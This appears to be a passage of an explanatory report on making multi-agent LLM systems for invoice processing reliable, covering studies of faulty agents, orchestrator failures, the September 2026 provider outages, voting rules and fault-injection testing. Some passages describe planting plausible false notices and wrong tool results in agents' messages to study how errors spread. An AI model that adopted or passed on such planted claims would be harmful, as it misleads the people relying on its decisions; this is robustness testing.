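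Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six systems on programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts. They made one agent in each system faulty, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the exact figures are mainly of historical interest.

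| Structure | How the agents work together | Loss of performance |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |
| Flat | The agents all talk to one another | 10.5% |
| Hierarchical | One agent oversees others | 5.5% |

In both hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was a worker below the central agent. One was a debater whose arguments went to a judge, and the other was a solver whose work went to a critic. The experiment therefore measured how well a sound central agent copes with a faulty worker.

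Part of the advantage may also come from redundancy. Huang and colleagues point out that the agent at the top sees several answers to the same question. In the linear systems, no other agent did the faulty programmer's job. The choice of tasks may also have exaggerated the difference, because one linear and one flat system ran only on programming, where a faulty agent lowered performance by 22.6%, compared with 4.7% in translation.

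Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, also put the fault at the centre. They planted a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source, then counted how many agents adopted it. In two frameworks with a central agent, they compared planting it there with planting it in a worker:

| Framework | Agents affected by an error at the centre | Agents affected by an error in a worker |
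|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% |
| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% |

In a related test, they planted the notice in the first agent of each of six frameworks. In five of them, every agent eventually adopted it, even though some of these systems had agents whose job was to review the work.

Xie and colleagues describe the spread with a simple formula. If an agent reads *n* messages that contain the error, and each has a probability β of convincing it, the agent adopts the error with probability

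1 − (1 − β)^*n*.

For systems with a central agent, they estimated β at 0.67 and found almost no recovery once an agent had adopted the error. If the central agent has the error, a worker that reads its messages would therefore have a 67% chance of adopting it within one round, 89% within two and 96% within three. An error that starts in a worker has to pass through the central agent to reach the other workers, and the low figures in the table suggest that it seldom did.

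These are percentages of agents that adopted the error, not of final answers that were wrong, but they are still consistent with Huang and colleagues' results. A central agent that works correctly keeps its workers' errors from spreading, but if it makes an error itself, that error spreads to all the agents.

Whether a central agent is worth having depends on how often the decisions are right before it reviews them. Suppose it reviews every decision and corrects half of the wrong ones. If a single agent that is right 90% of the time makes the decisions, the review helps as long as it makes fewer than one in 18 right decisions wrong. If five such agents decide by majority vote, the limit drops to about one in 230, because the vote leaves so few errors to correct.

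### The figures for error amplification

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) published figures in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that seem to favour central control much more strongly. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, and reported an "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator.

That does not mean that independent agents failed 17 times as often. In the revised version of the paper, the factor is an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the text that the agents produced. The success rates in the same paper allow a direct comparison of failures:

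| Structure | Error amplification | Tasks completed | Failures relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Agents debating as equals | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator with workers | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Orchestrator, with workers also talking | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failures between about 1.1 and 1.3. The amplification factor by itself did not significantly predict success after they controlled for the other differences between the systems.

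The independent agents never voted. A program joined their outputs without comparing them, so their poor result isn't evidence against majority voting. Each agent in a team also had a smaller budget than the single agent, because every structure had the same total budget.

The results behind this average varied widely by task. An orchestrator with workers did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where the workers could study different documents at the same time. It did 50.3% worse at planning in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. On average, it also needed 3.8 times as many turns as a single agent. For the invoices, an orchestrator is mainly useful if the work divides into parts that agents can do separately.

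### How many failures begin with the orchestrator

A vote among the workers cannot prevent failures that begin with the orchestrator. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined failed tasks from four systems in which GPT-4o directed other agents. They sorted the failures by hand into planning and routing errors by the orchestrator and tool-use errors by the workers. On average, the orchestrator caused 67.7% of the failures. Its share was highest, at 79.0%, in a system that searched for documents and combined what it found.

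By that count, even making every worker perfect would remove only about a third of the failures, so a system that fails on 30% of its tasks would still fail on about 20%.

The orchestrator's share is probably somewhat too high. Zhu and colleagues explain that orchestrators often compensate for workers' errors by changing the plan, which gives them more to keep track of. If the orchestrator then loses track, the failure counts as its own, even though a worker's error led to it. The figures also come from an older model, but they are still a good reason for a company to sort its own failures in the same way before paying for more voters.

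A model that is good at solving tasks may be a poor orchestrator. In a separate test, GPT-5 got 25.1% of the orchestration steps right when it reasoned at length and 30.2% when it reasoned briefly, which also used about 69% fewer tokens. Zhu and colleagues suspect that long reasoning crowds out the instructions and the workers' reports. The company should test candidates specifically on orchestration, rather than choose whichever model reads invoices best.

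### Three providers down on the same morning

On September 3, 2026, services from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI (the developer of the Grok models) failed at overlapping times. Walker (2026) noted in *Widespread AI outage underway* that such outages are common but that it is unusual for all three services to fail at once. The times below are in Pacific Time and come mostly from ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*.

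| Company | Main services affected | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude and Claude Code | 6:23 a.m. | 9:16 a.m. |
| SpaceXAI | Grok | about 6:30 a.m. | 10:05 a.m. |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT and Codex | 7:43 a.m. | 9:15 a.m. |

Ticong (2026) compared the companies' incident records in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and found that all three had problems at the same time for 93 minutes. The services may not have been failing for all of that time. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI fixed a routing error at about 8:17 a.m. and later recorded another period of errors. Some users could still reach the services, but a company with one agent from each provider might have received no votes.

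At least two of the companies had a business connection that their product names do not reveal. SpaceX had rented its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, June 2026). On the day of the outages, SpaceXAI said its Memphis computing centre had failed and apologised to its "impacted compute partners" without naming them. Anthropic attributed its outage to an infrastructure problem.

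This makes a shared cause for the Claude and Grok outages plausible, but nobody has confirmed one. Anthropic also uses computing capacity from other companies, including Amazon and Google. ITPro had reported that Anthropic was renting all of Colossus 1's capacity, so Grok was presumably running on other machines. A common fault would then have to be in something the sites share, such as a power supply or network connection.

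OpenAI's outage is even harder to connect to the others. OpenAI blamed the routing error, though some people suggested that users switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported no downtime, and the network company Cloudflare said its services were working normally.

If three providers were each down 0.5% of the time and their outages were unrelated, all three would be down together for about four seconds a year on average. An overlap of up to 93 minutes therefore suggests a connection but does not prove one. Outages may be more common during busy working hours, which would make them overlap more often even without a shared part. Providers can also fail together if many customers switch to the same backup at once.

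### Removing or duplicating the shared parts

The easiest way to deal with a shared part is often to replace it with something simpler. For example, an ordinary program can replace a language model that counts the votes, unless the votes are long reports. The machine that runs the program can also fail, so the system should save every vote where a second machine can read it and repeat the count.

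A program can sometimes replace the orchestrator too, by using the order number on each invoice to look up the delivery record. The program is less flexible, since it fails when the number is missing or a supplier combines two orders. If that is too limiting, the company can keep the orchestrator and have a program check its choice. If the check catches nine out of ten wrong records and sends those invoices to a person, the share of wrong decisions falls from 5.8% to 1.3%, and the person has to look at 4.5% of the invoices.

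Alternatively, each agent could find the delivery record itself. The table is based on three assumptions: each search finds the right record 95% of the time, an agent with the right record decides correctly 90% of the time, and an agent with the wrong record always errs.

| Arrangement | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| One search for all five agents | 94.2% |
| One search for an unlimited number of agents | 95.0% |
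| Five searches, with half of each one's errors common to all | 96.0% |
| Five searches with unrelated errors | 97.6% |

Separate searches make each agent less dependent on the others, but the company pays for five searches instead of one and has to give all five agents access to its records. The benefit disappears if every search fails for the same reason, for example because two suppliers have nearly the same name. Using different search methods, such as one by order number and one by date and supplier, makes that less likely.

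A standby orchestrator protects against crashes. If the main orchestrator is unavailable 1% of the time, the company loses more than three and a half days a year. If a standby fails equally often but independently, both are down for less than an hour a year. To achieve this, the standby needs a different provider, different machines and access to a log of the work already done.

If the main orchestrator is slow but has not failed, the standby may take over while the main one is still working, and both may order the same payment. A common safeguard is a permission that only one orchestrator can hold at a time and that expires unless the holder renews it. The service that grants the permission becomes another shared part, but it is much simpler than an orchestrator, so it is easier to make reliable.

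A standby does not help if the main orchestrator keeps running but chooses the wrong document. To catch that error, both orchestrators have to work on every invoice so that a program can compare their choices. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only 0.25% of invoices. They disagree on 9.5% to 9.75%, and those invoices go to a person. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions would share many errors, so comparing their choices would catch far fewer.

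A system can also check the messages between agents. Huang and colleagues added an agent that reviews and corrects messages, and told the other agents to challenge what they receive. In the two most vulnerable systems, this combination recovered up to 96.4% of the lost performance. Xie and colleagues built a filter that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. It blocks claims that contradict those and can search for outside evidence on uncertain ones. To save money, it can limit that search to messages from central agents. The filter kept the planted error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs.

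The same idea would suit the invoice agents' shared memory, where a note about a supplier's habits would count as confirmed only if it came with a supporting document. But a filter that reads every message is a new shared part. If it wrongly blocks the line about the missing chairs, none of the agents will see that line.

### Preparing a second provider

A second provider protects against the failure of the first only if the agents can switch to it. Ticong points out that software tied to one provider needs a switching procedure set up in advance. The company also needs working accounts, permissions and prompts for the second model, and has to keep them up to date. It should test the switch before an outage, using the methods in the next section.

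The second model may be less accurate or make different mistakes, so the company has to test the vote again with that model included. Running agents from both providers all the time avoids a sudden switch, but a weaker model can lower the accuracy of every vote. Keeping the second provider only for emergencies avoids this, but nobody may notice if its connection stops working.

The company should also ask both providers where their models run. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that such assessments should cover the infrastructure under the AI providers too. Providers may refuse to answer or move their work between data centres. Running an open-weight model on the company's own machines would remove most of this uncertainty, but the company would have to buy and maintain hardware it rarely uses.

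For many tasks, waiting is cheaper than any of these measures. All three services recovered within four hours on September 3, and most invoices can wait that long. The system can queue them and process them when the agents are available again. A second provider is easier to justify for work that cannot wait, such as answering customers or stopping a fraudulent payment.

### When too few votes arrive

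The company also has to decide in advance what happens if some agents don't answer. Many programs take the majority of the votes they receive, so if only one agent answers, it can approve a payment alone. A safer rule requires three matching votes, however many agents respond. The table compares the two rules for independent agents that are each right 90% of the time.

| Votes received | Majority of votes received: right / wrong / undecided | Three matching votes: right / wrong / undecided |
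|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.1% / 0.9% / 0% | 99.1% / 0.9% / 0% |
| 4 | 94.8% / 0.4% / 4.9% | 94.8% / 0.4% / 4.9% |
| 3 | 97.2% / 2.8% / 0% | 72.9% / 0.1% / 27.0% |
| 2 | 81.0% / 1.0% / 18.0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |
| 1 | 90.0% / 10.0% / 0% | 0% / 0% / 100% |

With the fixed requirement, losing agents never makes wrong decisions more common, but it leaves more invoices undecided, including all of them when fewer than three agents respond. The company can keep these in the queue or send the urgent ones to a person. If an outage lasts all day, the company will need enough people to handle the urgent invoices.

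Agents may time out more often on long or complicated invoices, where the remaining agents are also more likely to be wrong. The table doesn't account for this because it is based on agents dropping out at random. The company should use its graded invoices to check how accurate incomplete votes are. If three matching votes are less reliable when two agents have timed out, it should send those invoices to a person as well.

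## Testing the system by making agents fail on purpose

Outages and shared mistakes may be rare, so a company could wait months to learn how its voting system handles them. Fault injection means causing these failures on purpose and observing what happens. The company should do this on a copy of the system that cannot make real payments.

### Choosing the faults

A small program between the agents and the services they use can cause most faults without any change to the agents. It can block a request, delay an answer or replace it with a different one. The test plan has to specify the kind of fault, where it occurs and how many agents it affects at once. Here is a plan for five invoice agents that need three matching votes, tested on invoices with missing goods:

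| Fault | Agents affected | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| No answer | 1 or 2 | The remaining agents decide if three of them agree |
| No answer | 3 | The invoice waits in the queue |
| Vote arrives after the deadline | 1 | The aggregator ignores it and does not count it for the next invoice |
| Vote without an invoice number | 1 | The aggregator rejects and records it |
| Wrong vote, "pay" | 1 or 2 | "Hold" wins if the other agents are right |
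| Wrong vote, "pay" | 3 | The vote fails, so a separate check has to stop the payment |
| False delivery record | All 5 | A comparison with the warehouse's count raises an alarm |
| One provider switched off | All that use it | A second provider takes over, or invoices wait |

Combinations matter too. If two agents are silent and one is wrong, only two right votes remain, and the invoice should wait.

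How long a fault lasts also affects the result. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* describes a tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues that alters the replies of language models. The tool can cause a single fault, a fault on every call (as with an expired account key), random faults on 30% of calls, or a burst that ends after three calls. Retrying helps with a short burst but not with an expired key.

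The company should decide what counts as a pass before it runs the tests. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* recommends written criteria for when the backup should start, how much performance may drop and how long recovery may take.

### Comparing runs with and without the fault

A mistake that a system makes during a test might have happened without the deliberate fault. To help check whether the fault caused it, the company uses matched runs, processing each invoice once normally and once with the fault while keeping everything else the same.

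Agents' answers vary from run to run, so some results will change without any fault. Suppose the system decides 297 of 300 invoices correctly in a normal run, and gets 9 of those 297 wrong when one provider is off. If a second normal run gets 3 of the 297 wrong, the fault probably explains only about 6 of the 9 errors.

The testing software can also affect the results. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, checked for this by running every task without their software, with the software passing everything through unchanged, and with the software injecting faults. They also recorded whether each fault occurred. In 12.2% of the runs meant to contain faults, no fault occurred, in some cases because the agent never called a tool. Leaving those runs out raised the measured performance loss from 60% to 67%.

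For each pair of runs, the company should record whether the final decision was right, whether the system noticed the fault, how long it took to recover and whether it gave a wrong result without warning. The last outcome is the most dangerous, because nobody knows that the payment needs checking.

The test should also save every agent's vote, because a correct final result can hide errors along the way. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this in a system that sent the same evidence by two routes. In one set of faulty runs, the system completed every task, but an agent had accepted bad evidence in 97.2% of those runs. A vote can similarly hide a failing agent until a second one fails.

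Average recovery times can be misleading because a few slow runs can dominate them. In *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026) delayed one model call by a second in ChatDev, a system of programming agents. Runs took 48 seconds longer on average, but the median increase was 14 seconds. Ordinary variation between runs may explain part of both increases.

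### Obvious faults and quiet ones

The main fault-injection studies from August to November 2026 tested single agents, debate, extra message routes and replacement agents, but none tested a majority vote among agents doing the same task. Their results are still useful for choosing tests, especially the finding that agents cope much better with explicit errors than with plausible false information.

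In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent set-ups passed about 92% of runs in which a tool openly failed, but only about 48% of runs in which it returned bad data. Zhou and colleagues carried out more than 29,000 runs, some normal and others with disturbed messages between agents. Among failures with complete records, 20.7% gave no immediate warning. This rose to 76.2% when part of a message was missing but the rest was still readable. When the final evidence did not arrive, every failure gave a warning.

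AgentChaos found a similar pattern when it cut off a model's reply. This did more damage than any other single kind of fault, yet diagnostic methods identified it only 4.3% of the time. A missing vote is easy to detect, but a report that has lost its last paragraph may look complete. Agents should therefore end each answer with a fixed marker that the aggregator can check for.

Iannillo and colleagues based their mix of faults on problems reported in 1,774 open-source tool projects. About 71% of the injected faults were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or unusable content, and 10% were delays or missing replies. Most of the faults were permanent, partly because people tend to report problems that persist. Single agents still completed 93% of their tasks, but their average score fell from 8.1 to 3.2 out of 10, so completion is a poor measure of whether a system has survived a fault.

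Under faults, the model with 120 billion parameters kept no more of its normal score than the one with 20 billion. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest advantage for the larger model, and both models belong to the same family. A company should test a more capable model under faults before assuming that it will handle them better.

*OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) examined how errors travel through a chain of calculations. One Claude model carried out every stage. When a tool failed, the model did the calculation itself and always reached the right final answer. When instructions were ambiguous, it succeeded 30% of the time. It never recovered from a corrupted earlier value, conflicting results or a step taken too early, and retrying did not help.

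That result is partly built into the test, because each stage uses the number from the stage before. In a more informative experiment, the model recovered 67% of the time when it had the correct earlier value and permission to repair errors, but only 8% of the time without that value. Telling an invoice agent to "check carefully" is unlikely to help if it has no second source to check against.

### Second routes and replacement agents

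Zhou and colleagues also compared three ways of connecting agents. In two of them, the worker's evidence could reach the agent making the final decision by only one route. In the third, called Flat, the worker also sent its evidence directly to that agent. Flat systems succeeded in 53.0% of the runs with faults, compared with about 3% for the other two. The figures are low partly because a correct answer could count as a failure if the required evidence was missing.

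The second route raised success by about 66 percentage points when the final evidence message was lost, but by less than one point when the fault occurred before the routes separated. A shared delivery record limits a vote in the same way. Huang and colleagues found that systems with a central agent coped best with a faulty worker, but here such a system did no better than a simple chain because its evidence also had only one route.

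The researchers then added checks that could reject bad evidence and request it again. The table shows how many of 18 runs succeeded with these checks:

| Where the fault occurred | One route | Two routes |
|---|---|---|
| First delivery of the evidence | 18 | 18 |
| First delivery and repeat deliveries | 0 | 18 |
| Every route | 0 | 0 |

Another approach is to replace agents that fail. *MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) gives each agent a checker that compares the agent's work with the requirements of its role. If an agent times out or repeatedly fails the check, a separate agent creates a replacement with revised instructions. In one test, each agent had a 30% chance of stopping. In another, agents could stop, receive scrambled instructions or have their output scrambled.

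| Method, on GPQA-Diamond | No faults | Agents stop | All three faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| MA-Mesh | 67.7% | 61.9% | 61.5% |
| Reviewing agents, as proposed by Huang and colleagues | 65.2% | 35.4% | 16.3% |
| Debate with a judge | 66.5% | 26.8% | 15.3% |

Replacing a failed agent clearly helps when agents have different jobs and no other agent can do the missing work. Voters can already substitute for each other, so replacing one would probably help less. If each of five voters independently had a 30% chance of stopping, at least three would remain 83.7% of the time. MA-Mesh also assumes that its checkers and the agent that creates replacements never fail. These are new shared parts, so the company would have to test them too.

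AgentChaos tested five systems, including one based on debate. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, faults lowered the debate system's accuracy on a set of programming problems by 24 percentage points on average, compared with 49 for a chain of specialised agents. In the published figures, the chain did worst with every model, but debate came third of four with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and first with GPT-5.2. This contradicts the project's statement that the ranking of systems was the same with all four models tested.

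### How many clean runs are enough

A test without any failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p* and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

For small *p*, the left side is close to *e*^(−*pn*), and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The limit is therefore

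*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

With 95% confidence, the true failure rate is below this value. Every failure during the test increases the number of runs needed:

| Failures seen | Runs needed to show a rate below 1% | Runs needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | about 470 | about 4,700 |
| 2 | about 630 | about 6,300 |

For 300 clean runs, the Clopper-Pearson interval described earlier puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 1.2% rather than 1% because it is two-sided and leaves only 2.5% on each side. Demonstrating the Six Sigma Agent's advertised rate of 3.4 errors per million would take almost 900,000 clean runs by the one-sided rule. Zhou and colleagues' 18 successes in 18 runs are compatible with a failure rate of up to 15%.

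The runs have to be independent, so each one should use a different invoice. Each kind of fault also needs its own test. If the company divides 300 clean runs evenly among ten kinds of fault, the limit for each kind is about 10%.

Fault injection lets rare situations be tested with far fewer runs. Suppose a provider is down 0.5% of the time, and 300 simulated outages without a wrong decision show that the system decides wrongly in fewer than 1% of cases during an outage. If real outages resemble the simulated ones, they cause wrong decisions on fewer than 0.005% of all invoices. Showing this by watching normal operation would take about 60,000 invoices without such an error.

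### What injected faults leave out

Fault injection measures how a system responds to a failure, not how often that failure happens. Forcing three of five agents to wrongly vote "pay" will always defeat a majority vote. The graded invoices used to measure shared errors have to be used to estimate how often three agents make that mistake on their own.

Many tests also make agents fail independently, which is the easiest case for a vote. If each of five agents is unavailable 1% of the time and their failures are independent, fewer than three are available for about one invoice in 100,000. If all five depend on one provider that is down 1% of the time, fewer than three are available for one invoice in 100. Tests that stop agents one at a time would not reveal this difference.

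Injected faults are also often crude. In the MA-Mesh tests, scrambling could mean deleting 60% of the words or replacing them with random characters, which is much easier to notice than a delivery record that shows 40 instead of 38. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) describes a better test, which replaces a correct tool result with a plausible wrong one in the right format. The company can do the same by giving all five agents the record of a different delivery from the same supplier.

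Even then, the test covers only mistakes that someone has thought of. Real incidents are a good source of new ones, and AWS recommends adding them to the tests every quarter.

### Watching disagreement in daily use

Once the system is running, disagreement can reveal a failing agent even when the correct answers aren't known. If five independent agents are each right 90% of the time, each one votes against the majority on about 10% of invoices. If one agent's accuracy drops to 70%, that rises to about 29% for that agent. At 100 invoices a day, the company could notice the change within a day or two. It should track each agent separately, because the majority vote may still be right almost every time despite the failing agent.

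Disagreement can also rise for a harmless reason, such as a week with many split deliveries. Comparing similar invoices helps to distinguish this from a fault.

Low disagreement does not prove that the agents are working well. Suppose a broken search tool starts giving all five agents the wrong delivery record for 20% of invoices, and on those invoices they all answer "pay" when they should answer "hold". The share of unanimous votes rises from 59% to 67%, while the accuracy of the vote falls from 99.1% to 79.3%. An alarm set only for rising disagreement would not go off, so the company should also investigate sudden falls in disagreement.

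People also need to check a random sample of unanimous decisions. In this example, about 30% of them would be wrong, so checking ten would reveal at least one error 97% of the time. Detecting rarer shared errors takes larger samples, and the 3/*n* rule also applies here. The company can also regularly send the agents invoices with known errors, as long as the payment system cannot pay those invoices.

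A model update can change how accurate an agent is and which mistakes it shares with the others. The company should rerun the graded invoices and the fault tests before the updated version handles real payments. AWS advises blocking a release if the system has become worse at handling failures. It also recommends fault-injection tests at least once a month, which can catch changes that a provider has not announced.
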